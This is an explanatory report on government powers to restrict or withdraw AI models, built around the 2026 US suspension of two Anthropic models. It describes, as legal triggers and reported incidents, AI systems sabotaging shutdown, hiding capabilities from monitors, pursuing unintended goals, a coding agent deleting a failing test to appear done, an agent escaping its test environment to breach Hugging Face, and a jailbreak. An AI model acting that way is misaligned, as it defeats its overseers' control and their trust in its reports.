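# How governments restrict or withdraw AI systems, and how the operators respond

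## What a withdrawal order asks, and of whom

A government withdraws an AI model when it limits the model's use, suspends it or takes it out of service for good. Governments seldom run the models themselves, so they have to act through operators, the companies and people who run a model or offer access to it, whether or not they built it. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the AI company had to find a way to enforce the ban. The effect of a withdrawal order therefore depends largely on who the operators are, what each can physically switch off and what each expects the others to do.

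### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. To use it, someone loads the weights onto specialised chips, usually in a data centre, and the chips compute an answer to each request, which engineers call inference. Most users never have a copy of the weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), which requires little more than an address and a key.

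Cloud companies mainly rent out computing power, but they also resell AI models, and the contract determines who can shut a model off. Amazon's cloud company, AWS (2026), announced Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the June order, both on its own service, Amazon Bedrock, and on a platform that Anthropic operates. For Bedrock, AWS's *Data protection* describes how the company copies a model developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team runs and the developer cannot enter. Anthropic would then have no direct means of stopping the Bedrock copy. This is consistent with Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*, which reports that on 12 June Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions.

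Customers can buy both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through Microsoft and receive similar bills from it, but different companies run the models. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* states that Anthropic operates its service, even where the chips are Microsoft's. Microsoft runs inference for OpenAI's models itself, as InfoQ (2026) reported in an article on the trouble this difference causes European customers. An official who wants a model turned off would therefore have to write to Anthropic for its own models and to Microsoft for OpenAI's.

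### The degrees of government action

The mildest order is a restriction, which leaves the model in service but limits who may use it or for what. The June 2026 directive was formally a restriction. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that it did not order a general shutdown. Restrictions can also apply to functions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill and not a law, lists several graded measures short of a shutdown, including throttling (slowing the model's responses) and disabling a single capability. It also provides for moving whatever depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

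A suspension takes the model out of service for a time. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX among its precedents. The US aviation regulator grounded two versions of the plane in March 2019 and lifted the ban the following year. Operators can bear a suspension because they expect it to end, but AI law gives them little basis for that expectation. Perez, a law professor, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. He found that only seven had binding stopping requirements and that none gave a complete account of when operation may resume. An operator that does not know the conditions for restarting can hardly tell a suspension from a permanent withdrawal.

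In the narrow sense, a withdrawal is any measure to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, as Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines it. In an American example, also among Perez's precedents, the Federal Trade Commission in 2021 ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from its users' pictures.

A recall applies to copies that other people already have. Under the same article, it covers returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service, or disabling it for those who use it. AWS's handling of its copy of Fable 5 comes close, except that the request came from the developer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) used the word "recalling" for the whole episode, although most of its customers had never had a copy to return.

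A more severe restriction is not always harder to carry out. To bar only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have had to sort its users by nationality, which it could not do. Switching the models off for everyone required no such sorting, so Anthropic suspended them entirely, although the order only restricted who could use them. Over-compliance means switching off more than an order requires because the narrower step is impossible or too risky.

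Anthropic's enforcement staff can, however, throttle, suspend or terminate a single organisation's access for breaking the usage policy, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies have over models in use. The company keeps accounts by organisation, not by nationality. An order aimed at certain users has a fair chance of affecting only them if the operator already distinguishes them from its other users.

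### Who holds a switch

A withdrawal order works only on someone who has both the technical means to stop a system and a legal duty to do so, and people often have only one of the two. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In about 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have intervened in cases such as fraud or deepfakes, they mostly lacked legal authority, while for physical harms and autonomous systems people mostly lacked the technical means. These incidents are accidents and abuses, not government orders, and the results depend on the two models' judgement. Still, a model's operators can also lack the legal authority or the technical means to stop it.

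| Position | What it can switch off | Can the government name it? | Can the government reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own service, single accounts, and any resale service that it operates | Yes | Yes, if it is in the country |
| Cloud reseller | The copy that it runs, and the chips that it rents to others | Yes | Usually, through its domestic business |
| Deployer (uses the model in its own product or work) | Its own use, and its own copy if it has one | Often only from a supplier's customer records | Yes, if it is in the country, but there may be thousands |
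| Foreign host | The copy on its machines | Often | Only with help from its own government or its suppliers |
| Holder of downloaded weights | Its own copy | Often not | Only once someone has identified it |

The developer is the obvious recipient of a withdrawal order, but it cannot always shut down every system built on its model. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) warns that developers who release their model weights, or lose them in a leak, will in effect be unable to decommission the systems that others build with them. A developer that rents its hardware also needs the cloud company's cooperation. The same document suggests a direct line to that company, so that it can physically cut off the machines when the developer asks.

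An order may affect deployers even if it isn't addressed to them. After the June directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of users. If they did, a hospital or bank with the model in its software would have to sort users by nationality, which Anthropic could not do.

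Legal categories fit these positions badly. The EU AI Act counts importers, distributors and authorised representatives among its "operators". An authorised representative is a person in the Union with a written mandate from the provider of a system or model. The authorities can contact the representative, who may be unable to turn the system off. Someone who runs a system at home for private purposes is not a "deployer" under the Act, even though that person has a working copy.

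How much such a private copy matters depends on hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that releasing weights does not by itself spread a capability on a large scale, because running the model for many users takes specialised chips that most people cannot afford and that are mostly in centralised clusters. The argument is weaker for small models, which need less equipment. It would fail if many private machines could share the work in a decentralised network, which the paper describes as a possibility that developers are actively pursuing.

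### What an operator can do with an order

The simplest response is to comply, and a company can do so while objecting loudly. OpenAI delayed its model GPT-5.6 in 2026 at the government's request, even though the request rested on voluntary agreements. According to Perez, it complied under protest. An operator can also do more than the order requires. It can negotiate, as Anthropic did, returning its two models to service in stages after training a filter against the weakness that worried the government. It can also sue. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fable 5 et Mythos 5 suspendus* (2026) noted that Anthropic's court challenge to an earlier Pentagon decision labelling it a supply-chain risk was still pending in June.

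The remaining responses are more troublesome for a government. An operator can relocate the model or the business to another country. It can conceal the model, either by keeping it running while the authorities believe it is off or by never letting them learn of it. Several operators can also refuse together, each counting on the others.

An operator that opposes an order lawfully uses the procedures the law provides and obeys the order while it is in force. Under the House bill, an operator could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The operator could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The petition would not suspend the order, so the operator would have to keep the model off while it argued its case or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

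Evasion means keeping the prohibited service going out of the government's sight or reach. Relocation is evasion when a company moves so that it can keep supplying the users an order covers, but a move made before any order exists is an ordinary business decision. Open refusal is harder to classify, because it breaks the order but the government still knows where the model is and whom to take to court. Concealment removes that knowledge too, which for a dangerous model may be worse than the breach itself. The public record is a poor guide to how common each response is, because successful concealment doesn't leave documents the way lawsuits and protests do.

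### Ten operators, one model

Suppose ten operators run the same model, each with its own copy of the weights. The government knows of eight within the country: the developer, two cloud companies, and five businesses that run the model under licence on their own machines. The ninth is a hosting company abroad. The government has not identified the tenth.

Suppose each of the ten operators serves 100 customers. If the developer alone obeys, its customers can move to the other nine, which gain about eleven each. The developer loses all its business from the model, but just as many people still use it. If all eight domestic operators obey, 800 customers need a new provider, and the remaining two operators would need five times their present capacity to take them all, which they probably do not have. Eight operators obeying together would therefore achieve a great deal, but one obeying alone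 may achieve nothing, so each operator's sacrifice makes sense only if most of the others make it too.

The threat of punishment also weakens as more operators refuse. Suppose the government can investigate and penalise only two operators at a time, and the fine is $20 million a day. An operator that refuses alone can expect to pay the full fine. If all eight refuse and the government picks two at random, each has a one in four chance of being fined, so its expected fine is $5 million a day. This example is too simple, because a government that can return later and fine operators for every day they refused makes joint refusal much less safe, provided the operators believe it will return.

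Operators will look to the first cases for evidence. If the developer complies and has its model back within weeks, complying will seem less risky to the other seven. If a court lifts the order against one cloud company, the second will bring the same challenge. If the host abroad keeps selling to domestic customers without interference, the operators that complied may see their former customers switch to it.

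The government may not be able to send all eight the same order. The U.S. House of Representatives bill, as introduced, covers only operators that offer a model to third parties and that, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It exempts those who run or supply a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The developer and the two cloud companies might well meet that test. The five licensed businesses probably would not, unless the Secretary widened the definition. They could then lawfully carry on while the developer's machines were shut down.

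## The legal powers to restrict or withdraw a model

The five licensed businesses in that example could carry on because the bill would give the government no power over them. Every withdrawal order needs a legal basis, which determines who may give the order, what they must establish first, the penalty for disobeying and how far a court can interfere. By December 2026 the European Union had powers designed for AI. The United States had improvised one from export law, and federal and California politicians had proposed four more.

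### The European Union

The EU AI Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies build it into their products. A system is what the user interacts with, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most systems.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request. It would normally start by demanding documents. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model itself, through an API or the source code. An alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt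 such an evaluation.

Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider, though the provider cannot insist on one. If the model poses a systemic risk, the provider can use the dialogue to offer commitments, such as strengthening a safeguard. The Commission can then make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The provider keeps its model on the market, and the Commission can enforce the commitments without having to show that the model should be withdrawn.

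The article is vague about what the Commission must find before it withdraws a model. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For withdrawal, the text requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect at least as strong a finding for withdrawal, because it is much harsher and EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

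Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. The Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine. A legal challenge does not by itself suspend the Commission's decision, so a provider that wants to keep supplying the model in the meantime has to ask the court for interim relief.

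National authorities have a similar power over systems under Article 79. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's requirements, the authority tells the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. If the operator does too little, the authority can ban the system from its national market or withdraw it. The Commission and the other member states then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure stands. Otherwise it stands, and the other member states must take suitable measures of their own. Under Article 82, an authority can also act against a system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous.

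The Commission has been able to use its powers over models only since 2 August 2026. Four months is little time for an evaluation, a dialogue and a decision, so an order by December would be surprising. No order under Article 93 or Article 79 has been confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the Commission could make a request without announcing it. The best-known European suspension of an AI service came earlier, under privacy law. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

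### A letter from the Commerce Department

The United States had no statute of this kind when it acted against Anthropic in June. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) and *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) both identify the most likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department decides which American goods and know-how need an export licence.

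Export law can apply to a model that never leaves its data centre because the rules cover "technology", which includes information as well as physical goods. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Sharing it with an Indian engineer in San Francisco, for example, can count as an export to India.

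A new licence requirement normally applies to everyone and goes through a public process in which companies can comment on a draft. Commerce can avoid this by informing a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. A company without a licence has to stop that activity as soon as the letter arrives. Just Security says the authority covers activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and that Commerce has used it fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concerned dealings with specific buyers, whereas the June letter apparently covered every foreign national. Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

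It is unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers several possibilities. The weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem. The government could also treat some of the model's answers as exports, because the rules define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but would justify blocking all foreign users only if the model's filters could not be trusted. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could be.

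A third possibility is that access to the running model counts as an export. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Yet Anthropic described receiving a ban on access.

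An operator that doubts the theory takes a considerable risk by testing it. A wilful breach of the 2018 Act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil penalty is the greater of about $300,000, which Commerce adjusts for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. The Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to ask a court whether an agency acted reasonably. The operator can apply for a licence, complain to the department or argue that the order is unconstitutional, but it can't easily get a judge to review the evidence against its model.

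Rozenshtein accepts that the authority is plausible but objects that no standard governs its use. The export rules don't specify how dangerous a model must be, who should test it or what the developer must do to get the order lifted. The government reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and without a published test nobody could tell whether Anthropic's models were more dangerous or the government simply disliked the company. He concludes that Congress should create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process.

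### Bills before Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, comes closest to a general off switch. Besides the $500 million revenue test, it has a size test, which a system meets if its training took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The Department of Homeland Security would apply the law through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and would update the definitions in both tests every year. Companies that meet the tests would have to keep the technical means to stop a model's inference, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut down the whole system. Companies that did not could face penalties of up to $2 million a day.

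The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and only on finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
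- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. Defying it could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

This trigger is too narrow in one respect and too wide in another. The incident must already have occurred, so the department could not act on a warning. The June directive followed a report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. That jailbreak would probably not have qualified, because a tester found the weakness and the model had not pursued any goal of its own. The loss-of-control clause, however, sets no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished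 could arguably meet it, and only the proportionality requirement would limit the government's response.

The AI kill switch bill exempts incidents during structured testing. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered that breach, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could argue that the testing exemption didn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, the main kind of test it exempts, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agent had got out of its environment. A court would have to decide. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions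 for restarting.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with a weapon that is not otherwise publicly available, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the developer's control.

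A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. Each order would have to include its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. A developer that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime. No other federal body could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause would make it harder for an administration to repeat the June letter, although it could still say it was controlling exports for some other reason.

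Broader bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and halt advanced development until the department had staff and safety rules. According to The Standard (2026), the House version would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system or deploy an unreleased one. Models already in service could apparently keep running unchanged. The ban on modification could stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a dangerous weakness, unless the bill makes an exception.

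The bills would ban superintelligence outright. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A determined regulator might argue that some models in service already meet this definition, in which case the ban would require their withdrawal. The Standard reports that people who recklessly breach certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others a ten-year ban from the industry.

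None of these bills had become law by the end of November 2026. H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and the two Sanders-Casar bills were also in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted H.R. 9917 passed before the old Congress ended. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds interest in AI legislation from both parties but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

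### California

California may act sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024, but *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported in September that he had taken the idea up again after a series of incidents with AI agents. In November his administration published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which state officials prepared with advice from four outside experts. Its main recommendations, listed in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), are that the state set baseline standards, that independent bodies test models throughout development and use, and that companies be required to have verified plans for shutting their models down. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

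The developer would have the first chance to act. The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*) or is unable to (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and rescind the order once the danger has passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate the incident.

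An order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. If the court took ten days to decide on the injunction, the model would be off for that time even if the officials were wrong, but delaying the order until the court decided would leave a dangerous model running if they were right. H.R. 9917 also lets an order take effect before the court decides. For emergencies this seems the better choice, provided that the court is quick and officials need strong evidence, though neither condition is certain until the legislature writes the law.

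The recommendations are not binding, and California has no such shutdown power. Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted legislation, and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. The federal FRONTIER Act, as Trahan's office summarised it in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which would limit much of California's plan. That list does not include emergency shutdowns, so a developer might have to answer to both federal and California authorities, under different tests. According to a later summary from Trahan, dated 19 November, the bill would keep the more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

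### Voluntary promises and control before release

The Trump administration has preferred to seek promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies agree to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. These commitments are voluntary, and the Accord suggests only that turning them into law may make sense "over time". It does not let officials order a shutdown or fine a company that breaks its promise.

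The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has little more authority of its own. Its leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They are to coordinate policy and report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the Force is considering mandatory incident reporting, but it can only recommend this to the president. After Anthropic's agents submitted incomplete visa applications on a State Department website, Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, said that the government had told the company to help those affected and patch their systems. This instruction had no obvious basis in statute. The agencies the members run do have powers, such as the one the Federal Trade Commission used against Everalbum.

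Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration has nevertheless built a licensing system in practice. It has not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a system is hard to reconcile with the president's executive order, which, as The Standard notes, rules out mandatory licensing before release. A company that must deal with the same government over export letters and federal contracts may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

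China openly controls the release of AI models. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the company cannot launch a large language model until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, accepts its registration. Officials can also suspend a service that breaks the rules and does not correct the fault. Blocking a model before launch is much easier than withdrawing it later, because no hospital or bank depends on it yet and the company loses only expected revenue. But the filing deals largely with content, including political content, and the rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. A review before launch also cannot catch a weakness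 that somebody discovers after release, as happened with Fable 5.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that US export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, and that the United States could regulate AI at home, as China and European states do, without stifling competition. If they are right, the June letter relied on the wrong branch of law. A domestic safety order could have specified the danger and applied equally to Americans, who can misuse a jailbroken model just as foreigners can.

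### Who should hold the power

The best argument for a standing shutdown power is that governments will act without one. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that the United States has no trusted process for evaluating the risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies, so it resorts to emergency export controls and closed-door pressure. Operators would be better off with a law that set out the test, the procedure and the appeal process in advance. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Lieu makes a similar case for "clear authority and process". Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days before the June letter that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, though he also wanted protection against political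 favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* questions whether the government should have a kill switch to use whenever someone finds a vulnerability, since all software has vulnerabilities and developers patch them. This is a good objection to the June letter but a weaker one to the FRONTIER Act, which would have required Commerce to connect the flaw to an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic maintained that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. If that was true, the Secretary would have struggled to show that Fable 5 gave help "not otherwise publicly available".

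Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The powers and proposals do differ on all of this:

| Power | Who decides | On what finding | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | No date in the article |
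| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authority, with Commission review if anyone objects | The system poses a risk and breaks the Act | No date in the article |
| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | No published standard for models | When Commerce grants a licence or lifts the requirement |
| H.R. 9917 (bill) | Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | No date in the bill |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Department | Imminent catastrophic risk | After 45 or 90 days, unless renewed |
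| Sanders-Casar (bills) | Congress, through the pause itself | None for an individual model | When the new department is staffed and has its rules |
| California (recommendation) | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | When the danger has passed |

Better drafting could address much of the complaint about timing. The FRONTIER Act shows that a bill can define the danger, limit how long an order lasts and require conditions for lifting it. Its definition still depends on a forecast, and experts may disagree about whether a risk is imminent, but the parties would at least know which question they were disputing.

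An order under H.R. 9917 may not shut off every copy of a model, because it binds only the company that receives it. If Homeland Security sent an order only to the developer, the developer would have to notify the model's other operators as far as practicable, but the bill would not require it to stop them. The bill also requires the recipient to preserve the weights. This is sensible, because investigators may need them and a company that wins its appeal could restore the model, but a working copy would remain even after a full shutdown.

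The hardest choice to get right is who decides. In most of these schemes an executive official makes the first decision, and the executive branch may also be the company's customer or its opponent in court. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring the largest developers to retain a licensed independent assessor, which must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A referral would give an order some support from outside politics, but the Secretary could also act without one. Congress could require the assessor's agreement for every order, but that would give a private body paid by the developer a veto over an emergency shutdown.

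## How an order is carried out: the 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, made the decision in June 2026. His letter reached Anthropic late on a Friday afternoon, and by ten that evening the company had switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers worldwide. Fable 5 was back in service less than three weeks later. The public record is unusually detailed, but much of it comes from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to the companies, who contradict one another.

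### From launch to letter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software. Customers could get Fable 5 the same day from Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft and others, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

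Federal agencies had been trying out Mythos for several weeks before the launch, and some officials were worried about it, but the administration did not stop the release, The Irish Times reported. Anthropic claimed that it had explicit approval for Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Two days earlier, a source close to the company had claimed only that officials were told and did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

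Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Anthropic was in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label, and around the start of June the administration had threatened it with export controls. The White House told Axios that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had withdrawn that access without needing a threat. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, the jailbreak may have been only the last of several reasons for the order.

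Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two sources familiar with Amazon. In July, a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, about Jassy's role, which he would neither confirm nor deny. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

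The accounts of Friday 12 June differ most. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified threat to national security. The AI Corner's *The US government switched off Anthropic’s most powerful model* paraphrases a public statement by David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that he had declined. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Both statements could be true if the company was willing to work on a fix but not to switch the models off in the meantime.

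The Decoder instead places the 90-minute deadline after the letter. It is more likely that the deadline came first, because Herrera and Nolan also put it before the letter. In that case, it expired at 2:30 p.m. with both models still running, and the letter followed at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time.

Until further notice, the letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere, according to the copy seen by Bloomberg and quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It explained how to apply for a licence but did not mention switching anything off for Americans. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, found that the letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as outside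 lawyers had supposed. Kessler told the committee that such letters do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Commerce can therefore issue them quickly, but nobody outside the department has to ask beforehand how a letter will affect a model's users.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Asking users to declare their citizenship would have been risky, because they could answer falsely and the letter threatened criminal penalties. Suspending access for everyone was the only step Anthropic could be sure would satisfy the order, and officials had reportedly demanded it by telephone a few hours earlier.

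Over-compliance of this kind has little downside for the government, because the people it wants to exclude lose access along with everybody else. The operator and the users whom the order did not mention bear the loss. A government that wants a model taken offline, but has only an export law to use, may therefore get what it wants by ordering a narrower restriction that the operator can't implement.

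The parties could have found a narrower measure with more time. Anthropic keeps accounts by organisation, and the government already had a list of organisations. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos some weeks earlier. The letter could have exempted the American ones, as long as the exemption also covered their foreign employees. But after those approvals Anthropic reportedly added about 50 names, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. By June the administration may no longer have trusted Anthropic's choices.

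### Cutting off customers, clouds and staff

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded when Fable 5 stopped working. He could still use it in Anthropic's app at 9:01 p.m., after the company had announced the suspension, so he set a script to send the model a greeting about once a minute. The script worked at 9:57 but failed at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Engineers can usually stop a hosted model faster than that, so much of the delay was probably spent on legal advice and on the calls in which Amodei tried to change the officials' minds.

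The cloud companies also had to cut off access, so Anthropic asked AWS to revoke it that evening. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms first, on 1 July, and promised only to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. Foundry had to wait even though Anthropic runs that service itself, so the delay cannot be due only to other companies holding copies of the model.

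The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so turning off the public service did not settle who inside the company could use the models. Axios reported that many foreign-born staff needed them for their work. Anthropic could have blocked only the employees the order covered, because American employers must check the right to work of everyone they hire and so know far more about their staff than about their customers. Anthropic did not explain in either of its public statements how it handled employee access.

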